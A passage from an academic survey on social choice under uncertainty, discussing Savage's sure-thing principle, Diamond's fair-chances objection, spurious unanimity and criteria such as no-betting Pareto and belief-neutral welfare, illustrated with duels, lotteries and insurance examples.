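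Dietrich's second condition is weak because it applies only when the members agree about the probability of every event. A stronger condition would require the group to respect the members' indifference between two acts whenever the members agree about the probabilities of the events on which those acts depend, even if they disagree about other events. Dietrich conjectures that a group could then satisfy the other conditions only by taking all its beliefs from one member.

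## Fair chances as a reason for society to reject the principle

A society that gives up P3 and P4 can keep P2 and still respect its members' unanimous preferences, even if they hold different beliefs. Diamond's 1967 objection challenges P2 itself, and it applies even when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

Suppose a government has one indivisible good, such as a donated kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. The government can give it to Ann, or toss a fair coin and give it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. Either way, only one of them gets it, but Diamond thought the government should toss the coin because this gives Bob a "fair shake."

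The American judge Baldwin reasoned similarly at the trial of a seaman who had helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. He thought the crew should have drawn lots. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, find two arguments in his remarks: a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing, and it guards against partiality. Guarding against partiality is compatible with the sure-thing principle. If officials who choose freely tend to take bribes, choosing freely and drawing lots have different outcomes, and society can prefer the lottery for that reason. Only the idea that an equal chance matters in itself conflicts with the principle.

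### How the toss violates P2 and P3

As before, a means that Ann gets the good and b means that Bob does. We write (a, b) for the toss that gives Ann the good on heads and Bob the good on tails, so (a, a) gives Ann the good outright. A society that values fair chances prefers (a, b) to (a, a). For the same reason, it prefers (b, a) to (b, b), which gives Bob the good outright.

The acts in each pair have the same outcome on heads and differ only on tails. Society prefers b to a on tails if Ann would have won on heads, but a to b if Bob would have won on heads. This violates P2, under which the shared outcome on heads cannot affect society's preference between the two acts.

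These preferences also violate P3. If society prefers (a, b) to (a, a), P3 implies that it prefers b to a in general, and if it prefers (b, a) to (b, b), P3 implies that it prefers a to b. Because each act yields a single outcome on tails, these preferences violate even A1, the condition that P2 and P3 have in common. The town with the shelter and the pool could give up P3 and keep P2, and the pension fund could give up P2 and keep P3, but a society that agrees with Diamond has to give up both.

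Mongin and Pivato point out that statewise dominance is enough to cause the conflict. If society treats Ann and Bob alike, it is indifferent between a and b. The toss and the outright gift are then equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance makes them equally good overall. Now suppose holding the toss slightly reduces the value of the good. Whichever way the coin lands, society would rather have given the undamaged good to Ann, yet someone who cares about fair chances may still want the toss.

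Sen noticed that the objection also requires a stronger kind of comparison between people than Harsanyi's theorem does. Society can add up utilities by comparing only how much each person gains or loses, but it has to compare how well off Ann and Bob are to say that they start on an equal footing.

### Functions that reward an even chance

P2 forced society's value for an act to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Without P2, society can combine those expected utilities in other ways. Suppose the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If Ann gets it outright, the expected utilities are 1 and 0, and if society tosses the coin, they are 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, but their products are 0 and 0.25, so a society that ranks acts by the product will toss the coin.

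Epstein and Segal derived a family of such functions from axioms. They assumed that the members maximise expected utility, that society's ranking is continuous and that it satisfies strong Pareto. They then added two conditions:

- Randomisation preference: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, but one member prefers the first and another prefers the second, then society strictly prefers to toss a fair coin between them.
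- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, then it does not matter which of them gets the larger probability when society mixes them. For example, giving Ann two chances in three and Bob one is as good as the reverse.

If society preferred to give Ann the two chances, it would be favouring her despite having judged that her claim and Bob's balance. Epstein and Segal stress that the condition is reasonable only for chances. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally may still care whether she gets two thirds of the bottle and a third of the steak or the reverse, because she would consume both together. With a lottery, she gets only one of them.

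They proved that society must then rank acts by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, that is, one built from their squares, their products in pairs and the numbers themselves. A simple case for two people is

W = c(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where c is between 0 and 1. If c were exactly 1, W would be the square of U₁ + U₂ and would rank acts as the sum does. A smaller c means that society is more averse to inequality. With c = 1/2, W equals three times the square of the average expected utility, minus the variance between the two people.

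| Act | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Quadratic, c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (a, b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (b, a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry because society's score follows a parabola as Bob's chance rises from 0 to 1 and Ann's falls. If the score is the same at 0 and 1, the parabola is symmetric about one half, so a chance of one third for Bob scores the same as two thirds. If society also prefers to randomise, the score is highest when Bob's chance is one half.

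The quadratic society will give up some of the good's value for fairness. With c = 1/2, it would still toss the coin if doing so reduced the value of the good by as much as 18%, even though it would prefer giving Ann the good at full value to either outcome of the toss. This violates the strict form of statewise dominance.

Sprumont reached a product by a different route. He did not set out to reward fair chances. Instead, he required that adding a new outcome never change how society ranks two existing acts, provided everyone finds the new outcome at least as good as the one she originally considered worst. Together with weak Pareto and a continuity condition, this leaves only weighted products of the form

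U₁ʷ × U₂¹⁻ʷ,

where each person's worst outcome has utility 0. The weight w may depend on the members' beliefs but not on their tastes. With equal weights, the product ranks acts as in the table. It also works for the states s and t, about which Ann and Bob disagree. The act "a if s, b if t" scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so society prefers it to the coin's 0.25, as both members do. With unequal weights, society prefers a biased coin. If w is 2/3, for instance, the best lottery gives Ann two chances in three.

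The product is 0 whenever someone is certain to get her worst outcome, so it ranks giving the good to Ann equal to destroying it. Ann prefers to have the good and Bob is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires society to prefer giving it to her. Sprumont's rule satisfies only weak Pareto. The quadratic function avoids the problem as long as c is above 0.

A society that gives up expected utility need not care about fair chances. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2020) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which neither the individuals nor society need satisfy any of the axioms specific to expected utility, yet society still does not prefer the toss. This is because the theorem assumes a strong condition of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's and Bob's names on tails alone makes nothing better or worse. That swap turns (a, a) into (a,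 b), so the two are equally good.

Conversely, even a society that adds up how much its members value each option can prefer the toss, if the members do not maximise expected utility. If Ann and Bob each valued an even chance of the good at 0.6, tossing the coin would be worth 1.2, while giving the good to Ann would be worth only 1. But society would then be tossing the coin because its members like even chances, which is not Diamond's reason.

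### Whether societies are exempt from the principle

In 1975 Harsanyi replied that social choices are not exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to individuals. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the sure-thing principle "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. Sen answered that this begs the question. Diamond's example is supposed to test whether the principle is a standard of rationality, so one cannot dismiss the example by citing the principle.

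The contrast between societies and individuals may also be misleading. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagined a mother with one present and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather decide by a random draw than hand it to one of them. She is a single person with ordinary beliefs, and she violates P2 in the same way as Diamond's government. Diamond's objection therefore applies to anyone who must allocate something among people with equal claims. It does not apply to Savage's businessman, because only his own money was at stake.

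### Tossing the coin a second time

Suppose the government tosses the coin and it lands heads. The government can now give Ann the good or toss again. If it preferred a toss to giving Ann the good before, it seems it should still prefer one now. By the same reasoning it should toss a third time, and so on, so nobody ever receives the good.

Machina replies that this argument treats a risk that has passed as if it had never existed. The mother wanted each child to have a chance of getting the present, not just for one of them to get it, and once she has held the draw, each has had that chance. If the losing child points out that his mother prefers draws to outright gifts and asks for another draw, she can answer that he has already had his chance.

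According to Epstein and Segal, society should still rank its options after heads as it ranked the complete plans containing them. But without P2, it must also consider what would have happened on tails, which is b in both plans. Under the product, the original plan scores 0.25. A plan to toss again after heads gives Ann a 0.25 chance and Bob a 0.75 chance, so it scores only 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Society therefore gives Ann the good after heads.

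If Ann's expected utility after heads is x and Bob's is y, their expected utilities for the complete plan are x/2 and (y + 1)/2. Society's new ranking uses the product of these, which is proportional to xy + x. Giving Ann the good now scores 1, tossing again scores 0.75, and giving it to Bob scores 0. Ann now counts for more than Bob, although society treated them equally before the toss and neither has made a better prediction. The weights shift because Bob would have won on tails, whereas in the earlier examples they shifted because people had given different probabilities to what happened.

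The shift can also affect how society divides other goods. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to each, and society also has two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. A society that multiplies expected utilities would plan to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But if it recalculated the product after the toss without taking the toss into account, it would give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. The revised ranking, which does take the toss into account, keeps the equal split.

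Before the toss, both people would have wanted society to refuse the loser extra money, since each expects 7 if society keeps to the equal split and only 6.5 if the loser takes all the money. Refusing may still seem hard on someone who has just lost her chance of health. Whether the earlier preference justifies it depends on whether one thinks the loser is still bound by what she would have wanted then, which is the question Hayashi's grasshopper raised. The second toss is easier to refuse, because Ann would have had the same claim to another chance as Bob if she had lost.

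### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi also argued that an official lottery is unnecessary even if chances matter. Accidents of birth and life history already distribute talent and health at random, and he saw no reason why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be fairer than this "great lottery of life." Suppose genetic engineers could randomly reshuffle everyone's genes. Few people would consider the new distribution an improvement on the one they were born into.

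Epstein and Segal agree, but they think the example supports their own view. If everyone had the same chance of good genes before birth, the coin has already been tossed, and a reshuffle would be a second toss. Their society would oppose it. A utilitarian society would be indifferent, as Sen noted, which seems harder to accept. They make the same point about organs. Suppose transplants no longer carry any risk or cost, and someone's kidney fails. Society could let her bear the misfortune, or pick a healthy person at random and force the two to exchange kidneys. If only the sum of utilities matters, the two policies are equally good.

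These answers depend on when we start to count chances. Suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. If we start today and have no reason to prefer drafting either, we should draw lots. If we start before birth, a standing rule that the army drafts people with green eyes gave both an equal chance, because eye colour is determined at random. Epstein and Segal say that their theory does not specify the starting point or the weights people have at that point. This protects it from Harsanyi's examples, but it also means that the government cannot use the theory to decide whether Ann and Bob still have equal claims to the kidney, which is what it most needs to know. Other economists reply to Harsanyi that a lottery over who someone is need not obey the same axioms as a lottery over what happens to them.

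### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome accepted that the toss is fairer but denied that this counts against the sure-thing principle. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he proposed including the fairness of the procedure in the description of what happens.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the good after a fair toss | Bob gets the good after a fair toss |
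| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the good without a toss | Ann gets the good without a toss |

The two acts no longer have the same outcome on heads, so P2 does not apply to them. Suppose society assigns a value of 1 to either person getting the good and adds 0.2 for a fair procedure. The toss is then worth 1.2 on both heads and tails, and the outright gift is worth 1, so the toss dominates. Society also has no reason to toss again after heads, because the outcome already includes the fair toss.

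But if we can always redescribe outcomes, P2 may not rule out any preferences. The pension fund that disliked a wide gap between its best and worst payoffs could count a payoff of 4 in an even plan as a different outcome from a payoff of 4 in an uneven one. Its preferences would then satisfy P2, and so would almost any others.

Broome answered that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness qualifies because Bob has a real complaint if the government never gave him a chance, but a difference invented to rescue an axiom does not. This restriction keeps P2 from becoming empty, but Diamond and Harsanyi would then have to argue about whether a fair toss is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another, which P2 does not settle.

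Broome's proposal also fits badly with Savage's framework, as Broome himself recognised. Savage's axioms apply even to an act that yields "Ann gets the good after a fair toss" on both heads and tails. This act is self-contradictory, because a toss that Ann wins however the coin lands is not fair. The cook's plan to break only good eggs into the bowl was possible in principle, though beyond her powers. Without acts like Ann's, we can no longer use Savage's theorem to derive society's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. A society that redescribes its outcomes can still maximise expected utility, but it needs another justification for doing so.

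### Fairness in outcomes instead of chances

Harsanyi thought that anyone who believed summing utilities allowed too much inequality should give up the Pareto principle and keep the axioms of rational choice. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule of this kind that the economist Marc Fleurbaey developed in 2010. For each state, society finds the utility level e such that everyone having e would be as good as the distribution of utilities the act produces in that state. It then ranks acts by the expected value of e, called the expected equally distributed equivalent.

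How far e falls below the average depends on how much society dislikes inequality. Suppose it compares distributions by adding up the square roots of people's utilities. For two people, this gives

e = ((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)².

If both people have 1, e is 1. If one has 1 and the other has 0, the average is 0.5 but e is 0.25.

| Act | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Expected value of e |
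|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win or both lose | both win | both lose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one wins | Ann wins | Bob wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ann wins outright | Ann wins | Ann wins | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

This society satisfies P2 and statewise dominance, because it adds up one number for each state, but it does not satisfy ex ante Pareto. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between "both win or both lose" and "exactly one wins", while society prefers "both win or both lose". Suppose we bias the coin for that option, so that both win with probability 0.4. Ann and Bob then both strictly prefer "exactly one wins", which gives each of them a 0.5 chance, but society still ranks it lower, because it values "exactly one wins" at 0.25 and the other option at 0.4.

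One can defend society's preference by appealing to what society knows. If exactly one person will win, society knows that one will do well and the other will lose out, even though it does not know which. Ann's and Bob's preferences do not reflect this, because each considers only their own chance.

Fleurbaey kept the Pareto principle in two cases, when there is no risk and when all members are equally well off in each state. He proved that only rules of this form satisfy both conditions and statewise dominance. The idea of the proof is to replace the actual distribution in each state with one in which everyone has e. By dominance, society considers the new act as good as the old one. Everyone now has the same utility in each state, so the members all rank such acts by the expected value of e, and society has to agree with them.

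However, the rule does not yield Diamond's preference for the coin toss, since tossing the coin and giving the good to Ann both score 0.25. No society that satisfies P2 and considers a and b equally good can prefer the toss, however much it dislikes inequality.

Judging inequality by chances rather than outcomes can reverse the choice between two policies. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compared a policy that gives one person 3 and another 1 for certain with a coin toss that gives 4 to one of them and nothing to the other. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, so the product of their expected utilities is higher, 4 against 3. But one of them is sure to end up with nothing, and with square roots Fleurbaey's rule gives the toss 1, against about 1.87 for the certain policy. The difference matters for dangers such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which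 pose a small risk to everyone but may harm a few people severely. A society that judges inequality by outcomes will typically spend more on preventing them. Adler and Sanchirico preferred this approach, advising policymakers to "focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects."

Many people would like to honour both concerns by ranking "both win or both lose" above "exactly one wins", and that above giving the good to Ann outright. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a type of rule that can produce this ranking. Under it, society considers several ways of distributing weight across people and states, and scores each act by the lowest weighted average it gets under any of them. In Mongin and Pivato's example, one set of weights gives Ann 0.3 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and Bob 0.2 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Three other sets come from swapping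 the people, the sides of the coin or both. The lowest averages are 0.5 if both win or both lose, 0.4 if exactly one wins and 0.3 if Ann wins outright.

Any rule that produces this ranking violates both principles. Ann and Bob are indifferent between "both win or both lose" and "exactly one wins", so a society that prefers the first violates Pareto indifference. If it also treats Ann and Bob alike, it violates P2 by preferring the toss to an outright gift. Fleurbaey similarly complained that rules that average the two kinds of equality may have the faults of each.

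## Whether society should respect agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The impossibility theorems combine Savage's axioms with ex ante Pareto. Diamond criticized the axioms, but many economists think the problem is ex ante Pareto, and they usually illustrate it with a duel.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight at dawn, although either can still back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so he wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure he will win (the table uses 85%).

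| | First man wins | Second man wins | Expected utility by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Second man | −5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | 0.20 |

By ex ante Pareto, society should prefer the duel. But the two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a society that goes by the total would reject the duel whatever probability it gave to either result. No single belief could lead both men to fight, because the first wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if he thinks the first man's chance is below 1/6.

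Statewise dominance implies that society should reject the duel, because not fighting is better for society in both states. This holds even if society weights the two men unequally, unless one man's weight is more than five times the other's.

P2 does not rule out the duel. The weighted sum of expected utilities satisfies P2 and gives the duel a value of 0.20. It also favours the duel in each state. In the state where the first man wins, he contributes 0.85 × 1 to society's total and the second man contributes 0.15 × (−5), for a total of 0.10. The other state also contributes 0.10. So society prefers fighting given either result, and under D2, the case-by-case rule equivalent to P2, it should prefer fighting overall. Yet the same society would value a certain victory for the first man at 1 − 5 = −4. It ranks this outcome below "no duel" in general but above it in the state where he wins,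 which violates P3. Reasoning by cases therefore favours the duel under D2 and no duel under D3.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place. The men disagree about which result is better and about which is likely, and the two disagreements "cancel out." Howard Raiffa described a similar problem in 1968. A panel of experts may all prefer one option even though another is better by their average utilities and average probabilities. Raiffa thought the averages should prevail. The council that builds a river wall when both its members want a tax cut faces the same conflict between averages and unanimous preference.

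### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The name for such agreement, "spurious unanimity", comes from Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and which influenced the debate long before a journal published it. He assumes that everyone is rational and can give reasons for what they prefer. He also separates the Pareto principle from two ideas that lend it appeal. One is democracy, but voters may unanimously elect a candidate whom none of them likes best. The other is welfare, but a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even if stopping would be better for him. The Pareto principle concerns preferences, so it needs a defence of its own. Mongin thinks any defensible version must accept three premises:

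- The planner must have reasons for ranking one option above another.
- People's preferences are not in themselves such reasons.
- The planner may draw her reasons only from people's preferences and from their own reasons for them.

The first two premises require the planner to look at why people prefer what they do. She can adopt their reasons if they are compatible, but she cannot adopt them all if they conflict, and the third premise does not allow her to add her own rule for choosing between them. So agreement based on conflicting reasons does not bind her, though she has no reason to do the opposite either.

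Most of the argument rests on the second premise. Mongin supports it by pointing out that someone who prefers reading to exercise has not shown that he should read more, or that society owes him a library. He adds that a taste gains no authority when everyone shares it. This is persuasive for public spending, but less so for two people whose choice affects mainly themselves, because many liberals would say that what they want is reason enough.

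Mongin's own example is a public project. Everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they hope it will. Others cherish the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it should not base its case on the citizens' agreement. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same kind of agreement about a voting rule. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may all favour a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

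In Savage's framework a person's reasons are her probabilities and utilities, which makes spurious agreement very common. Suppose two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Mongin used P6 to show that one of them considers some event more likely than not and the other considers it less likely than not. If an act yields each person's preferred outcome in the case she considers more likely, both prefer it to the act with those outcomes swapped. "A grant for Ann if s, a grant for Bob if t" has this form, so the proof that strong Pareto conflicts with P3 relies on a spurious agreement.

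One remedy would be to respect unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. Mongin considered this and found that even a shared probability judgment can mislead. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A planner asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white gives "odd" a 90% chance, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black gives "even" a 90% chance. If both answer "odd", the planner can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. She should reject their shared judgment, and they would reject it themselves if they heard each other's answers. They are wrong because they have not shared what they know, a problem that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024)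 examines in another form.

Mongin also applied his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin thinks their agreement still gives society no reason to build the bridge. By this standard, ordinary trade would seem not to count as sound agreement, since buyers and sellers rarely want a deal for the same reason.

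Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, draw the line at beliefs, because tastes "cannot be wrong." They compare two trades. In one, two neighbours each have an apple and a banana. The first values an apple at two bananas, the second values a banana at two apples, and they swap. In the other, two people with a dollar each bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. The first gives this a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. The first person's utility can be written in both cases as

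⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂,

where x₁ is the number of apples, or of dollars if oil is expensive, and x₂ is the number of bananas, or of dollars if it is cheap. The mathematics is the same, but the neighbours can both be right about fruit, while the bettors cannot both be right about oil.

### Whether a probability can be wrong

Defenders of Pareto can use the same comparison to argue that if beliefs and tastes enter a person's choices in the same way, society should not override one and respect the other. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, argues that both are matters of personal taste. Sprumont credits him with the point that Savage's probabilities are just "an abstract system of weights". These weights may reflect both how likely a person thinks an event is and how much she cares about what happens if it occurs, in which case they cannot be mistaken.

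This matters in the duel. Suppose both men think the fight is an even match, but each cares 1.7 times as much as before about what happens in the state where he wins and 0.3 times as much about what happens in the state where he loses. Winning is then worth 1.7 to him and losing −1.5, so his expected utility is still 0.10 and he makes the same choices. But society's total is now 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2 whoever wins, so the duel is better than no duel in every state, and the two men's beliefs don't conflict.

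Few people would accept this description of the duel, in which a man's own death is less than a third as bad for him as we first supposed. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler treat probabilities as beliefs because people debate them and try to change each other's minds. Other evidence can also help. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, mention people who invest heavily in their own employer or in closely related firms and tend to lose money on these investments. These people cannot be spreading their risks, since that would mean investing elsewhere, and if they had inside knowledge they should be making money. The most likely remaining explanation is that their beliefs are mistaken.

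Sprumont accepts that people often disagree about what is likely, and that the Pareto principle is problematic when they do. But he thinks a satisfactory replacement needs a theory that separates the part of a person's probabilities that reflects what they think is likely from the rest. This demand is reasonable, because the separation is much harder for the man with the gravely ill wife than for the duellists.

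Duffie's other objection is that overriding people's wishes is paternalistic. If two investors know that they disagree, both want to bet, and nobody else will suffer, he sees no good reason to stop them. He would allow rules against bets that endanger others, for instance by threatening an important bank, and he is open to restrictions for addicted gamblers. He also doubts that regulators could enforce a ban, because anyone accused of betting could say she was protecting herself against a loss.

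Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that each bettor, by his own beliefs, harms the other. In the duel, the first man expects to gain 0.10, but if he is right about his chances, the second man should expect to lose 4.1. The second man could say the same about the first. The three economists call this an externality, the term for harm to third parties, though one of them admits to disliking this use of it. It differs from ordinary harm because the other man knows what his opponent thinks and still consents.

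Unanimity can also seem more reasonable than statewise dominance. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe a father choosing between two plans for his two children. He can pay for a three-year degree for each, or for eight years of study, up to a PhD, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child thinks she has only a one-third chance of doing better, so she expects about 2.7 years from the second plan and prefers the first. But whoever does better, the second plan gives the family a total of eight years of education instead of six. If welfare is measured in years of study and the children count equally, statewise dominance requires the father to overrule them both.

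The two degrees, however, may appeal partly because they treat the children equally. Under Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, three years for each child scores 3, while eight years for one and none for the other scores 2. A father who dislikes inequality can therefore fund both degrees without relying on the children's pessimism.

Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest a compromise. They require society to prefer an act only when everyone prefers it and it is also better for society in every state. This leads to a score of the form

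γ × (weighted sum of the members' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (society's own expected utility),

with γ between 0 and 1. With equal weights, any γ between 0.75 and 0.95 would forbid the duel and fund two degrees. Both parts of the score are sums over states, so this society satisfies P2, but its mixture of beliefs generally violates P3.

### Two tests for sound agreement

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that society respect a unanimous preference between acts only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the acts' outcomes. This restriction leads to social beliefs that are an average of individuals' beliefs. Two later tests of whether to respect unanimity apply even when people disagree about these probabilities.

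Under Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test, an act f "no-betting Pareto dominates" g if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone involved strictly prefers f by her own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability distribution under which everyone involved would strictly prefer f if they all believed it.

A person is involved if she prefers one act's outcome to the other's in at least one state. Nobody needs to actually hold the shared belief.

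The second condition can be stated without probabilities. A suitable belief exists exactly when, however we weight the people involved, their weighted total utility is higher under f in at least one state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, another picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains from f in that state. A random choice of state corresponds to a shared belief and a random choice of person to a set of weights, so the equivalence follows from the minimax theorem. The duel fails this condition because, with equal weights, the total is lower under f in both states.

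For comparison, suppose the shopkeeper on the river bank owns only a shop worth $100,000, which a flood would destroy. Her utility is the square root of her wealth in thousands of dollars. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss for $19,000, which would leave her with $81,000 and a utility of 9 whether or not there is a flood. If the chance of a flood is q, her expected utility without insurance is 10(1 − q), so she wants the policy if q is above 0.10. The insurer cares only about average profit and wants to sell the policy if q is below 0.19. She thinks the chance is 0.30 and the insurer thinks it is 0.12, so both agree to the deal. The policy passes the test because both would still want it if they shared any belief between 0.10 and 0.19.

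The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues ignores what people prefer based on their own beliefs. They begin with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about a pillow's filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure it was not. The loser would pay the winner $100. To settle the bet, they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

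The criterion treats every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable. One act is belief-neutral superior to another if its expected social welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. Not fighting is superior to the duel because its expected social welfare is 4 higher under every reasonable belief. It would remain superior unless society gave one man's welfare more than 41 times the weight of the other's.

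To evaluate the insurance policy, we have to put the shopkeeper's utility and the insurer's money on one scale. Suppose $1,000 for the insurer counts as 1/18, about what it is worth to the shopkeeper once she has insurance. The policy then raises expected welfare by (1 + 80q)/18, which is positive for every q.

| Test | Duel or no duel | Insurance or none |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | duel | insurance |
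| No-betting Pareto | no ranking | insurance |
| Belief-neutral criterion | no duel | insurance |

No-betting Pareto cannot rank "no duel" above the duel, because both men prefer to fight. It only removes one argument for the duel, which is all the original example was meant to do.

The belief-neutral criterion goes further, because under it a policy that everyone opposes can be superior even when nobody is betting. Suppose 1,000 motorists agree that 20 of them will crash, but each is sure that she will not be one of them. Each motorist loses 1 from the inconvenience of wearing a seat belt and 100 from crashing without one. If nobody wears a belt, the total loss is 2,000 under every average of their beliefs. If a law makes them all wear one, the total loss is 1,000, so the law is superior although every motorist opposes it. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic, but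 they limit the paternalism to groups. They would not apply the criterion to a single investor who puts her savings into one company, because she might be right, whereas the motorists cannot all be right.

### Where the tests run into trouble

A bet can pass the no-betting test if it is bundled with a large enough hedge. Suppose the shopkeeper buys twice as much cover for twice the price, leaving her with $162,000 after a flood and $62,000 otherwise. Given their own beliefs, she and the insurer both prefer this to the single policy. The extra cover is a pure bet, because no shared belief would make both of them want it. She would want it only if q were above 0.19, and the insurer only if q were below 0.19. But any shared belief between about 0.143 and 0.19 would make both prefer double cover to no insurance, so the deal as a whole passes. To catch such a bet, a regulator would have to test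 each part of the deal separately.

The test also depends on which states we list. Suppose we add to the duel a state in which both pistols misfire and the men go home with their honour, worth 1 to each. Both consider this impossible, so they want to fight for the same reasons as before. But if both gave a misfire a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly, each would expect 0.7 from the duel, so the duel now passes the test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler allow beliefs that nobody holds because if someone must be wrong, everyone might be. They admit that this makes the choice of states important. The belief-neutral criterion avoids the problem because no average of the men's beliefs gives a misfire any probability.

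In *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, Crès and Tvede (2018) find a more general difficulty. They consider four people who disagree about the price of oil. Some are gamblers, who care only about their average wealth, and the others are hedgers, who dislike risk.

| | Probability that oil is expensive | Dollars before trade (expensive, cheap) | Dollars after trade (expensive, cheap) |
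|---|---|---|---|
| First gambler | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Second gambler | 1/3 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| First hedger | 2/3 | 2, 0.1 | 1, 1.1 |
| Second hedger | 1/3 | 0.1, 2 | 1.1, 1 |

If the first gambler trades with the first hedger, they share a belief and both gain, so a regulator should allow it. The same is true of the second gambler and the second hedger. If both trades are acceptable separately, it seems the regulator should allow them together. But the same four changes in wealth could also come from a bet between the gamblers and a hedge between the hedgers. If the regulator allows these together, it seems she should also allow either one alone, and so she must allow the bet. Crès and Tvede prove that the only regulator who follows all three principles is one who allows every trade that everyone involved wants.

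No-betting Pareto violates the second principle. It allows each trade on its own but not the two together, because there is no shared belief under which both gamblers expect to gain. The third principle seems easier to give up. A regulator who knows who is trading with whom can allow two hedges and refuse a bet that would produce the same transfers. As Duffie points out, she would not know who is trading with whom on an anonymous exchange.

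No-betting Pareto also fails to remove the original conflict with Savage's axioms. Only Ann is involved in a choice between bets for her own grant, so her belief is enough to meet the second condition, and the same is true of Bob and his grant. Society must therefore still violate P4 by betting on s for her grant and on t for his. This did not trouble Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, who wanted to judge particular trades and did not assume that society ranks every pair of acts.

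The belief-neutral criterion does not rank Ann's two bets, because one is better by her beliefs and the other by Bob's. A society can therefore satisfy the criterion while maximising SEU with any average of its members' beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) extends the criterion to a planner who ranks every pair of policies and worries that her citizens' beliefs are distorted. Under the paper's first set of conditions, she adopts one citizen's beliefs rather than averaging everyone's.

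## Giving society an average of its members' beliefs

Society can have beliefs of its own if it may overrule some unanimous preferences. Gilboa and colleagues proposed that society should have to respect a unanimous preference between acts only when all members agree on the probabilities involved. Society can then maximise subjective expected utility (SEU), and so satisfy P2, P3 and P4, without having to copy any one member.

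### What agreed probabilities imply

An event is agreed if every member gives it the same probability, and an act is a lottery if its outcome depends only on agreed events. Under the restricted Pareto condition, society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The duel is not a lottery, because each man is confident of winning, so the condition does not apply to it.

The theorem assumes that the members and society all maximise SEU and that their probabilities are finely divisible, meaning that any event someone considers possible has a part that she considers possible but less likely. Restricted Pareto then holds exactly when

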